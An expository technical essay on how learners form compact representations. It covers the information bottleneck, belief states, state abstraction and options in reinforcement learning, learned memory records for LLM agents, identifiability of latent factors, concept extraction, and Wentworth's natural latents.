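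Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, look for a summary T of X that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term is the number of bits that the summary keeps about the data, and the second rewards it for the bits that concern Y. The parameter β is the highest price the learner will pay, in bits of memory, for one bit of information about Y. At β = 0 the best summary puts everything in one group, and as β grows the summary becomes as detailed as the data allow. The best assignment of inputs to groups satisfies

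p(t|x) ∝ p(t) exp(−β D(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)))

where D is the KL divergence. An input tends to join the group whose predictions about Y are closest to its own, and β controls how strict the matching is.

For the even process, parity takes 0.918 bits of memory and provides 0.918 bits about the future, so it is worth keeping at any β above 1. Below 1 nothing is worth keeping, since a summary can't carry more information about Y than it carries about X. The golden mean process never produces two 0s in a row but is otherwise random, and its causal state is the last symbol. Its statistical complexity is also 0.918 bits, but *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) calculates that its past and future share only log₂ 3 − 4/3 ≈ 0.25 bits. A learner choosing between remembering the last symbol and remembering nothing should therefore remember it only if β exceeds about 3.65.

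The user of the bottleneck method must choose Y. Tishby and colleagues give the example of a speech recording, for which Y might be a transcript, in which case a good summary can discard the speaker's voice, or the speaker's identity, in which case it can discard most of the words. *Optimal Causal Inference* (Still, Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) argues that for time series the natural Y is the future. It proves that if X is the past and Y the future, the bottleneck recovers the exact causal states in the limit as the penalty on memory shrinks towards zero. The result fails if the penalty is exactly zero, because a learner that keeps its entire history then scores as well as one that keeps only the causal state. Higher penalties produce a series of coarser approximations. The proof assumes that the learner knows the true probabilities, so for limited data Still and colleagues add a correction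 that stops the method from finding states in random fluctuations.

### Acting on partial observations

An agent that sees only the left half of the screen still needs to know where the block went after it crossed to the right. The standard approach is for the agent to maintain a belief state, a probability for each possible hidden state of the environment given everything it has done and seen. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

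b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where the sum runs over the previous states s. If the agent's model is right, the belief state is sufficient both for predicting and for choosing actions. (Whether success requires such a state, and whether trained transformers contain one, are separate questions.)

A learner that joins the even process midway also has a belief state. Before it sees anything, it assigns a probability of 2/3 to the even state. This probability is 1/2 after one 1 and 2/3 again after two, and it keeps alternating until the first 0, when the learner becomes certain that the process is in the even state.

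Belief states require a list of hidden states, which a learner starting from raw data doesn't have. In 2001, Michael Littman and Richard Sutton proposed predictive-state representations, which use predictions of observable events instead. Each prediction is the probability of seeing certain observations if the agent takes certain actions, and a well-chosen set of predictions determines all the others. For the even process, one prediction is enough, the probability q that the next symbol is 1. The learner sets q to 1/2 after a 0 and replaces q with 1/(2q) after a 1. This rule tracks the process as well as the belief state does without using parity, and the learner can check every value of q against what happens next.

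### Grouping states by what they are worth

An agent with a goal can often forget more than a pure predictor can. Reinforcement learning usually describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The optimal action value Q\*(s,a) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. A state abstraction groups states together so that the agent treats each group as a single state.

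*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) gives a small example with four positions in a ring. At each step the agent can go left, go right or stay, and it earns one point whenever it acts from position 1 or 3. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, starting at an odd position is worth 10 points and starting at an even one is worth 9. Suppose the agent can use only one yes-or-no concept to decide what to do. If the concept is "even", the agent stays at odd positions, moves from even ones, and averages 9.5 points over the four starts, the best possible average. If the concept is "divisible by three", the agent can't tell positions 1, 2 and 4 apart, and the average falls to 9.1.

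"Even" works because it is a bisimulation, a grouping in which members of a group earn the same rewards and every action takes them to the same groups with the same probabilities. A bisimulation is safe because it preserves a complete model of everything that affects reward. Grouping states by equal optimal action values can merge more states. Suppose one state leads to a guaranteed prize of one coin, and another leads to two coins or none with equal probability. A bisimulation has to separate these states, but their action values are the same because both prizes average one coin. Grouping by the best action alone can merge even more, such as a state worth 10 points and one worth 2 if the agent should turn left in both.

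Exact equality is rare in practice, and *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that finding an exact grouping often means solving the whole problem first, which defeats its purpose. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017), David Abel, D. Ellis Hershkowitz and Michael Littman therefore allow the action values within a group to differ by up to ε. The agent then loses at most

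2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with optimal behaviour. The derivation has two steps. An agent that plans with groups instead of states makes an error of up to ε at each step of its plan, and these errors add up to at most ε/(1−γ) in its estimate of any action's value. If its estimates are off by that much in either direction, it may prefer an action that is worse by twice as much. Repeating such choices forever multiplies the loss by another 1/(1−γ).

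With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the return is at most 10. If ε = 0.01, the bound on the loss is 2, a fifth of that maximum. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 200, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed the maximum return of 100. The bound can also be much larger than the actual loss. In the ring, the concept "divisible by three" has an ε of 1.9, which gives a bound of 380, but the largest actual loss from any starting position is 0.9.

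*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) gives a bound with separate terms for rewards and dynamics. The loss over an episode of H steps is at most of the order of Hη_R + ½H²η_P, where η_R and η_P measure how much rewards and transition probabilities differ within a group. If H is 10 and both differences are 0.01, the reward term is 0.1 and the dynamics term is 0.5. The dynamics term is larger because a wrong prediction about the next state affects all the rewards that follow.

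In return, a coarser grouping lets the agent learn faster. For one algorithm that Kandemir and Çelikok analyse, the main part of the performance lost while learning grows with the square root of the number of groups, so merging 10,000 states into 100 makes that part ten times smaller. However, a faulty grouping causes further losses in every episode. It may therefore be the best choice for an agent with little time to learn, even though an agent with more time should abandon it.

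### Grouping actions

Agents can also group decisions over time. An option, in the framework that Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh published in 1999, is a course of action that the agent can choose as a single step. It specifies the states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when to stop. "Go to the door" is an option in a building, even though it takes a different number of steps from each room. If an option started in state s runs for k steps and ends in state s′, its value is the expectation of

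r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k + γ^k V(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of continuing from there. The agent can compare options of different lengths with this formula, and it can plan without considering the steps inside them.

With four possible moves, there are about 10⁶⁰ different plans of 100 steps. If the agent instead has four options that each last ten steps, it has to compare only about a million plans. Unless it also keeps the single moves, it loses most of the original plans, possibly including the best one. Options also change which states matter. If every option ends at a door, the agent needs a plan for what to do at each door, but not on every tile of the floor.

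### Learning the grouping from data

So far someone has supplied the groups. Kandemir and Çelikok show that a learner that has to find them can fail badly if it looks for groups whose future it can predict. If it scores a grouping by how well the grouping predicts its own labels, one that merges everything into a single label gets a perfect score. A grouping that merges states with different best actions may also score well, and the agent can't detect the error from the data it collects while using that grouping. Rewarding the agent for information about its observations doesn't solve the problem, because the agent may then choose a worse action that produces many different observations. Kandemir and Çelikok find that learning is more reliable when all candidate groupings have to predict the same external quantity, such as value.

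Raman and colleagues also use value as the target. Their algorithm selects a limited number of yes-or-no concepts from a list that people can understand, so that states with different action values rarely look alike. It recovers sets of concepts that experts had chosen by hand, and its policies perform as well or better. The selection has to account for long-term consequences. In one example, the location of a door is useful only if the agent can first get the key.

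In November 2026, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues applied the idea to agents built on language models in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*. Such an agent usually rereads its whole history of observations and actions before every step. Chittepu and colleagues replaced the history with a short record, which a Python program updates from the previous record, the last action and the new observation. A language model wrote and revised candidate programs in an evolutionary search, while the agent stayed fixed. The search accepted a program if the agent kept at least 90% of its original success rate and read less text than it did with a simple baseline program. The tests used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and ScienceWorld, a similar simulation of school science experiments.

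| Task family | Tokens read per step, full history → learned record | Success rate, full history → learned record |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: pick and place | 281 → 82 | 1.00 → 0.96 |
| ALFWorld: cool and place | 561 → 167 | 0.76 → 0.74 |
| ALFWorld: heat and place | 555 → 172 | 0.74 → 0.85 |
| ALFWorld: clean and place | 519 → 245 | 0.74 → 0.72 |
| ALFWorld: look in light | 296 → 247 | 0.95 → 1.00 |
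| ALFWorld: two objects | 430 → 402 | 0.90 → 0.86 |
| ScienceWorld: classification | 395 → 169 | 0.50 → 0.44 |
| ScienceWorld: lifespan | 260 → 136 | 1.00 → 0.92 |
| ScienceWorld: genetics | 401 → 247 | 0.67 → 0.83 |
| ScienceWorld: forces | 394 → 412 | 0.42 → 0.75 |

Each family has only 12 to 47 test cases, so its success rate is noisy. The apparent gain on the forces tasks is due to chance, because the record for those tasks contained the same steps as the full history. Over three runs of all 254 cases, success with the learned records was 1.7 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to +5.3.

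The programs are readable, so we can see what each task requires. For picking up and placing an object, the record contains the agent's location, what it is holding, which containers it has searched and which phase of the task it has reached. When the agent finds the object, the program deletes the list of places still to search. For cleaning tasks, the record also lists which objects are already clean. When Chittepu and colleagues hid that list, success fell from 0.73 to 0.04 because the agent kept cleaning the same object until time ran out.

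A window of recent events was not an adequate substitute, much as in the even process. When the agent read only its most recent steps, limited to about the same number of tokens, its success rate was 10 points lower on average and 25.5 points lower on pick and place. In BabyAI, a maze-like game, the search produced a program that computes the agent's position by counting its moves and turns, and the agent read 95% less.

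The savings ranged from 71% for pick and place to 7% for the task with two objects, and were slightly negative for forces. For the last two tasks, the search found no structured record and ended with a log of the last 40 steps. A longer search might have done better, so the results don't prove that these tasks need more memory. The information recorded by the successful programs is stronger evidence that the right grouping depends on the task. For example, cleanliness is essential in one family of chores but useless in another set in the same kind of simulated house.

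### Would enough tasks settle the matter?

An agent that faces many tasks has to keep every distinction that any of them needs. If the set of tasks is rich enough, these distinctions are the ones that define the causal states. To see why, imagine a task for each possible sequence of future observations, which gives one point if exactly that sequence occurs. The task's value given some past is the probability of the sequence given that past. Two pasts with equal values on all these tasks therefore give the same distribution over futures, so they belong to the same causal state. For an agent that acts, the tasks must also cover every course of action. Defining the grouping then no longer requires memory of the task, and the description still omits the flicker on the screen, because past flicker doesn't help to predict anything.

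But the result depends on the agent's senses, since an agent with a better camera can have tasks and causal states that another agent lacks. It also assumes that the agent has enough memory to keep everything useful for any task. For processes with infinitely many causal states, which Shalizi and Crutchfield allow, an agent with limited memory has to drop some useful distinctions. Which ones it should drop depends on how often each task comes up and how much reward it brings, so the best description again depends on the tasks. Preparing for any task can also make learning harder. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that, in some environments with S states, an opponent who picks each new goal and starting point can raise any agent's regret by a factor of about S^(1/4) compared with a fixed goal, or about ten for 10,000 states.

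Even an agent with unlimited memory would learn only which situations to tell apart. Six yes-or-no tasks can be enough to distinguish all 49 positions of the block, since six answers have 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. If each task divides the positions arbitrarily, without regard to row or column, an agent can master all six without a variable for "row".

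## Can a learner recover the factors that actually generated its data?

Program A picks a row and a column for every frame on the 8×8 screen, so "row" is a real variable in the source, even if no task requires it. Whether a learner can recover it depends on whether it is identifiable. A latent variable is identifiable under a given set of assumptions if every model that satisfies them and reproduces the distribution of observations has the same latent variable, up to trivial changes such as renaming the factors or changing their units. This definition already assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so more frames or a larger network won't help with an unidentifiable factor, because some wrong answer will always fit equally well.

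Programs A and B illustrate the failure, since row and column account for the frames exactly as well as column and shift do. A learner that prefers short programs will choose A, which is a mistake if B generated the frames.

### Rotating two Gaussian factors

The simplest continuous case has two independent factors, s₁ and s₂, each with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. The learner sees a dot at the position (s₁, s₂). The density of the dots is

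p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

This depends only on a dot's distance from the origin, so the cloud of dots is round. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2  and  v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

Like the original pair, u and v are independent and Gaussian with variance 1, and they determine the dot's position exactly. A source that drew u and v and computed the position from them would produce the same cloud. The same is true for every other angle, so a learner cannot identify the original pair from any amount of passive data.

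When the mixing is linear, only Gaussian factors cause this problem. If s₁ and s₂ are instead uniform between −1 and 1, the dots fill a square. The sum u reaches its maximum only when both factors equal 1, and then v must be 0, so u and v are no longer independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) therefore searches for directions along which the data are independent. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that it recovers linearly mixed factors, up to their order, scale and sign, if at most one is Gaussian.

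### When the mixing is nonlinear

Cameras do not mix factors linearly. Nonlinear ICA therefore assumes only that the observations are x = f(s), where the factors s are independent and f is some unknown, smooth, invertible function. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning*, trace the central negative result to work by Georges Darmois in the 1950s. For any continuous data at all, a learner can compute

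zᵢ = P(Xᵢ ≤ xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

which is the percentile of each observed variable among cases that agree on all the earlier ones. These percentiles are always independent of each other.

Suppose s₁ and s₂ are uniform between 0 and 1, and the learner observes x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁. Let z₁ be the percentile of x₁, and z₂ the percentile of x₂ among observations with the same x₁. If s₁ = 0.2 and s₂ = 0.6, the sum is 0.8, which exceeds 32% of possible sums, so z₁ = 0.32. Among pairs that add up to 0.8, s₁ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, so z₂ = 0.25. These percentiles are independent and together determine the observation, but z₁ is only a rescaled sum. By this method, the first sensor always measures one of the "true" factors, and listing the sensors in another order gives a different set of factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues call this conclusion absurd. So independence alone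 is not enough to establish that a set of factors is correct.

### The impossibility theorem and 12,600 networks

In the 2010s, many researchers tried to train networks to produce disentangled representations, in which each variable tracks a single factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Any two or more independent factors with a density can be invertibly transformed in infinitely many ways that preserve their joint distribution but make every new variable depend on every original factor. One way is to convert each factor to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. A method given only the observations can't distinguish the original factors from the new variables, so it must be wrong about at least one of these two possible sources.

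Locatello and colleagues expected the theorem to surprise few specialists, and they also tested whether the methods worked despite it. They compared six methods, all variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Each variant adds a penalty intended to separate the factors. They trained each one with six penalty strengths, seven sets of simple images and 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 networks. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

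Some of the networks scored well, but there was no reliable way to identify them without knowing the true factors. Reconstruction error and similar measures predicted the scores poorly. Settings that had scored best in one test did at least as well as randomly chosen ones in 80.7% of trials when only the random seed changed, but in only 54.9% when the images and metric changed too. Higher disentanglement also didn't reliably reduce the number of examples a classifier needed.

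The theorem covers arbitrary sources. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem ignores any structure in real sources that could favour the right solution. Research has since focused on which kinds of structure are enough to recover the factors, extending some results that predate the experiment.

### Information that breaks the tie

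With the rotated Gaussian pair, most kinds of extra information help by revealing a situation in which u and v are no longer independent.

Time order is one source of such situations. Suppose s₁ changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one step and the next, and s₂ changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.1. The original factors are uncorrelated with each other at every delay. But the correlation between u now and v one step ago is (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4, which rules out the rotated pair. If both factors changed at the same rate, this correlation would be zero and would not reveal the rotation. For nonlinear mixing, Hyvärinen and Morioka proposed permutation-contrastive learning in 2017, which trains a network to distinguish real pairs of consecutive observations from pairs with shuffled times. If the factors are sufficiently dependent over time and not Gaussian, the network's features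 converge to the original factors, except that each may be rescaled.

Auxiliary labels can do the same without time order. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) assumes that each factor's distribution depends on an observed label, and that the factors are independent once the label is known. The label might be an image's class or a video's soundtrack. Suppose s₁ and s₂ both have a variance of 1 under one label, and the variance of s₁ rises to 4 under another. Then u and v are independent under the first label but have a covariance of 1.5 under the second. When data come from several environments, the environment can serve as the label, as long as the distribution of the factors differs between environments and the mixing stays the same.

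Paired views are observations that share some factors and differ in others, such as two photographs of one object in different light. If two dots share s₁ but s₂ is drawn separately for each, they lie on a vertical line, and only s₁ (or a function of it) is always the same for both. Often a learner can use paired views only to separate the shared factors, as a group, from the rest. On the screen, a learner can identify the column from pairs of frames that share it, but can't tell whether the other factor is the row or the shift, since both vary freely.

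An intervention changes one factor inside the source. Holding s₁ at 0 makes u equal to −v, so the rotated variables become perfectly correlated. Interventions matter most when the factors cause one another. A light switch and the brightness of a lamp are not independent, so a search for independent factors would miss them. Causal representation learning tries to recover such factors and the causal relations between them. Interventions also reveal the direction of the effect, because changing the switch affects the lamp but covering the lamp does not move the switch.

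A learner can also use sparse dependence, which doesn't require data from a second situation. If s₁ drives one sensor and s₂ drives the other, there are two links between factors and sensors. The alternative pair, u and v, has four links because each factor affects both sensors. A learner that prefers the fewest links will therefore choose the original pair, even though it is Gaussian. This preference is a form of compression, and it recovers the right factors only if the source really has few links. Other versions of this approach assume that each action, or each step in time, directly affects only a few factors.

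### Why acting helps

An agent can create the contrast it needs, while a passive learner has to wait for time, labels or accidents to supply it. For example, an agent with a button that raises the program's column variable could tell program A from program B by pressing it once. Locatello and colleagues listed learning through interaction among the promising ways around their theorem.

But the agent also needs assumptions about its actions. Suppose the frames come from program A, and the only button raises the row and the column together. The block then moves diagonally, which changes its column but not its shift. An agent that assumed each button changes exactly one factor would conclude that the factors are column and shift, and would be wrong. It also remains a spectator of anything that it cannot affect. (Working out an agent's model of the world from its behaviour is the reverse problem,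 and needs different theorems.)

### Comparing classes of things

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) starts from the psychological idea that children learn concepts by comparing different kinds of things. The learner receives observations with class labels, such as pictures of sharks and turtles. Hidden concepts generate the observations through an unknown smooth, invertible function, and an unknown table records which concepts each class affects. Sharks might have "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles "ocean" and "shell".

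The first theorem shows that, given two classes, the concepts unique to one can be separated from all the concepts of the other. Comparing sharks with turtles therefore separates "predator" and "sleek body" from "ocean" and "shell", but leaves the first two mixed with each other. The theorem assumes that the concepts are independent once the class is known. For example, "wings" and "feathers" generally occur together, but might be independent among birds. It also assumes that the classes influence the concepts in sufficiently varied ways, and that the learner's table has no more links than the true one (a sparsity assumption).

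Zheng and colleagues add a condition called structural diversity to separate every concept that depends on class. For each concept, there must be a group of classes in which only one class has it and the others together have every other concept. Adding a sleek fish that eats only plants would meet the condition for "predator". Among the shark, the turtle and this fish, only the shark is a predator, and the other two cover "ocean", "shell" and "sleek body". When every concept meets the condition, each is identifiable up to its own rescaling. A common alternative requires 2n + 1 classes for n concepts, or 21 for ten concepts, regardless of how the concepts are distributed.

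The condition can fail in ordinary cases. If all dog breeds share the features "barks" and "furry", comparing breeds can't separate the two. The pairwise theorem still applies to whatever differs between classes, so the learner can still recover some concepts but not others. Many earlier theorems guarantee nothing if an assumption fails for even one concept.

Zheng and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with known concepts. Their models recovered the concepts better, and more consistently between runs, when the data met the structural conditions. The researchers also trained models on five sets of real images. For pullovers, the strongest variables changed sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width. For photographs of human faces, some concepts remained entangled. The image results are weaker evidence, because the images have no record of the true factors and the researchers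 judged the variables by eye.

### Concepts as parts that belong together

*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) uses no labels. It restricts how concepts combine to produce an observation, on the principle that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. For example, the front half of a car can't move separately from the back half if the car is to stay intact, but the whole car can move without changing the street. Different concepts may still interact a little, as when a shiny cube reflects a cylinder.

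Derivatives make "complex" precise. Let a and b be two latent variables:

- If no pixel responds to both, they have no interaction.
- If a pixel's value is a + b, both matter, but changing a does not alter the effect of b. The second derivative ∂²f/∂a∂b is zero, and the interaction is first-order.
- If the value is ab, changing a does alter the effect of b. The interaction is second-order, because every third derivative that involves both variables is zero.

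The formal assumption is that, for some number n, variables from different concepts interact at most at order n, but if any single concept is split into two parts, those parts interact at order n + 1.

This identifies concepts because a learner can't reproduce the data if it splits one true concept between two "slots", the groups of variables that it reserves for separate concepts. The two parts of the concept interact at order n + 1, but the learner allows interactions only up to order n between slots. Further technical conditions ensure that a change of variables cannot hide the interaction. Brady and colleagues prove the result for n = 0, 1 and 2, and the first two cases recover or extend earlier theorems about visual objects. The same limit helps the learner handle new combinations of concepts, such as a chair on a beach. Terms that mix concepts can only be polynomials of degree n or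 less, so their values on familiar combinations determine their values on unfamiliar ones.

This principle divides concepts differently from the earlier examples. A pixel is black only if the block's row and column both match, so the effect of one depends on the other. Two blocks that never touch, however, hardly interact. By analogy, the block is the concept, and its row and column are parts of it. This is only an analogy because the theory requires smooth functions. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will separate the row from the column.

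For the test, Brady and colleagues trained a transformer to compress and redraw images. They penalized the amount of information in the latent variables and penalized pixels that drew on several slots. The Sprites dataset contains simple shapes that rarely overlap, and the CLEVR6 dataset contains objects with shadows and reflections. In the table, "match" measures how well the slots correspond to the true objects, and "separation" measures how much each pixel depends on a single slot. Scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

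| Model | Sprites: match | Sprites: separation | CLEVR6: match | CLEVR6: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no penalty | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Interaction penalty only | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Information penalty only | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Both penalties | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |
| Existing design that draws each object separately | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |

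The existing design separates objects better on CLEVR6 but, unlike the model with both penalties, fails to draw their reflections. However, most of the improvement over the plain transformer came from the information penalty. The interaction penalty, which corresponds most directly to the new principle, added at most 3.5 points. Brady and colleagues found that the information penalty sometimes reduces interactions by itself, which may partly explain this result. They tested only visual objects and did not test new combinations.

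### What concept extractors can identify

A trained network's activations are data too, and researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. But retraining the autoencoder on the same data with another random seed can produce a very different dictionary. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat this as a problem of identifiability.

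By their main theorem, the remaining ambiguity consists of the transformations of the concepts that keep both the distribution of concepts and the mixing within what the method assumes. In linear ICA, the assumption of linear mixing allows any invertible linear transformation. Assuming that the concepts are also independent and have equal variances leaves only rotations and reflections. Excluding Gaussians then leaves only reorderings and changes of sign.

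For sparse autoencoders, the relevant assumption is that at most s concepts are active at once. The dictionary of concept directions is then identifiable, up to order and scale, if every set of 2s directions is linearly independent. Otherwise, two different sparse codes can produce the same activations. For example, if the direction for "red square" is the sum of those for "red" and "square", the same activation could come from one concept or two. Ordinary sparse autoencoders do not enforce linear independence, so their dictionaries are not guaranteed to be identifiable.

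Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking the condition after training. An exact check is computationally intractable in general, so they point to bounds that are easier to compute. A standard bound confirms that a dictionary meets the condition if every pair of directions has a cosine below 1/(2s − 1), where s is the number of active concepts. For 50 active concepts, this limit is about 0.010. But among 65,536 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, some pair must have a cosine of at least 0.015. The bound therefore can't confirm the condition for a dictionary of that size with 50 active concepts, even if the condition holds.

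The theorem also assumes that every combination of up to s concepts sometimes occurs. With 65,536 concepts, there are more than 10¹⁷⁶ combinations of 50, so no dataset could contain them all. A weaker assumption may be enough, but this proof does not identify one.

### Can anyone check the assumptions?

Every positive result above excludes some possible sources by assumption, and real data may come from one of those sources. A learner can test some of its assumptions, for instance by measuring whether its recovered factors are independent at different delays or whether several of them look Gaussian. But it cannot confirm from passive data that the mixing was linear, because Darmois's construction gives a nonlinear alternative that fits equally well. Squires and Ravikumar leave open what a method identifies when no model in its assumed class fits the data.

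*CausalVerse* (2025) trained several methods on simulated physical scenes with known factors that did not satisfy the methods' assumptions. For contrastive learning, which learns from related views, the representation as a whole predicted the true factors almost perfectly, with an average R² of 0.97 on three scenes. But the average correlation between individual learned variables and individual factors was only 0.43, because the representation mixed the factors together. This method is designed to recover groups of factors, so the low correlation does not mean it failed at its own aim. However, *CausalVerse* reports that current methods in general fall substantially short of recovering single factors.

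Even when the true factors are known, scores that measure how well a learner recovered them can mislead. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) finds that every metric of identifiability fails in at least one common setting, and that more data does not correct the error. Suppose two true factors, s₁ and s₂, have a correlation of 0.9, and a learner returns 2s₁ + s₂ and s₁ + 2s₂. Each learned variable mixes both factors, but its correlation with its nearest factor is 0.99, so a researcher who looked only at that correlation would wrongly conclude that the learner had separated them.

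Practical success doesn't prove that a learner has recovered the true factors either. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a study that applied nonlinear ICA to magnetic recordings of brain activity from 652 people. The resulting features made it easier to tell when 24 other participants were meditating, but a mixture of the true sources could have helped too. Stronger evidence would come from stimulating one supposed source and checking whether the others respond as the model predicts.

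## When are two learners guaranteed to share a concept?

Two learners can understand each other even if neither has found the true factors behind their data. Their concepts may still match, or each may be able to translate its concepts into the other's. Since about 2020, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has studied the conditions that guarantee this. He started from what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, which makes one claim about the world and one about minds.

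### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The claim about the world is that large physical systems have small summaries that contain nearly everything about the system that matters far away. A turning gear has more than 10²⁰ atoms, but a few numbers, such as its speed of rotation, are enough to predict its effect on the rest of the machine. Noise and chaos make the effects of single atoms' vibrations unpredictable at that distance. The claim about minds is that many kinds of learners, including people and neural networks, end up using roughly the same summaries.

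Neither claim implies the other. One learner might track the gear's speed and its temperature, while another tracks only their product. Both would have small summaries, but the second learner couldn't tell a fast, cool gear from a slow, hot one. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who published a long analysis of Wentworth's work in 2023, therefore list a further claim that the hypothesis needs: the summaries that minds actually use must form a roughly discrete set rather than a continuum of such mixtures. Learners might also agree in a world without good summaries because they had the same teachers or training data.

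A box of gas shows how the hypothesis could be true. Nate Soares (2023), in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, considers how to predict the velocity of one particle after a long time. Someone who knew the starting state precisely enough, and had enough computing power, could simulate every collision. Anyone with much less can do no better than a bell-shaped distribution of velocities, whose width depends on the average energy. Extra intelligence doesn't help unless it makes the full simulation possible, so a person and a far more capable machine that still couldn't run it would both have to use energy, or something equivalent. Soares calls it a "wild hope" that concepts such as "tree" and "window" are like energy in this respect.

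### The telephone theorem

Wentworth's telephone theorem (2021) describes information passing along a chain, as in the children's game of telephone. X₀ influences X₁, X₁ influences X₂, and so on, with each variable depending only on the one before it. By the data processing inequality, the information that X_t carries about X₀ can't increase with t. It also can't fall below zero, so it approaches a limit, and links far along the chain lose almost none of what remains. The theorem shows that the best summary of X₀ available at each link converges to a quantity that later links pass on unchanged, so information that travels arbitrarily far is conserved. This gave Wentworth a candidate definition of an abstraction that doesn't refer to minds.

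The theorem's weakness is that it describes only the limit. Suppose each link copies a bit and gets it wrong 1% of the time. After ten links, 0.56 bits of information about the original remain. After a hundred, 0.013 bits remain, and in the limit none do. The theorem correctly classes this bit as lost, but it is still well worth having for a learner ten links away. Chan, Lang and Jenner think most interesting abstractions are of this kind. For example, the gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but is irrelevant in another galaxy.

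### Two observations and two models

Wentworth and Lorell replaced the infinite chain with two observations, X₁ and X₂, which might be two parts of a scene or one scene at two times. Alice and Bob each have a model of them. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. Alice and Bob assign the same joint distribution to X₁ and X₂.
2. Each agent's latent Λ satisfies mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent for someone who knows Λ: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

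Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob happens to use within these assumptions. The theorem proves that she has this guarantee exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy, so that she could work it out from either observation alone:

Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

On the 8×8 screen, suppose the source picks a row once and then shows two frames in that row, with a fresh random column for each. Either frame reveals the row, and the frames have nothing else in common, so "row" is a natural latent. Bob's latent must determine the row if it explains why the frames resemble each other. If the source instead fixes program B's "shift" and draws a fresh column for each frame, the row changes between frames and the natural latent is the shift.

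A short proof shows that a natural latent is enough. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But these two quantities are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Each value of Bob's latent therefore allows only one value of Alice's, so her latent is a function of his.

The other direction holds because Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent. Mediation is then trivial, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁ again. If Alice's latent has to be a function of every latent Bob might choose, it has to be a function of X₁. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so her latent has to be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

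This second half of the theorem relies on the case where Bob stores a raw observation without abstracting from it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore say that only natural latents have the guarantee "absent further constraints". If Alice knew that Bob compressed his data, a weaker condition might be enough.

A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other redundant variable. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the two differ only in their labels.

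### When the conditions hold only roughly

Real observations rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so the theorem needs a version with errors. Let Λ be any mediator and R any redundant variable. Then

H(R|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂)

The first term on the right is the information that the two observations still share once Λ is known. The other two measure how far each observation falls short of determining R. If all three are small, Λ nearly determines R. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof along these lines from standard facts about entropy. It adds that the argument works with Kolmogorov complexity in place of entropy, so it can apply to individual objects as well as probability distributions.

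Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin. Carol considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator because the flips are independent given the bias. The median is nearly redundant because the two batches give different medians only about 1.8% of the time, which happens when the bias is close to ½. The first batch determines its own median exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median.

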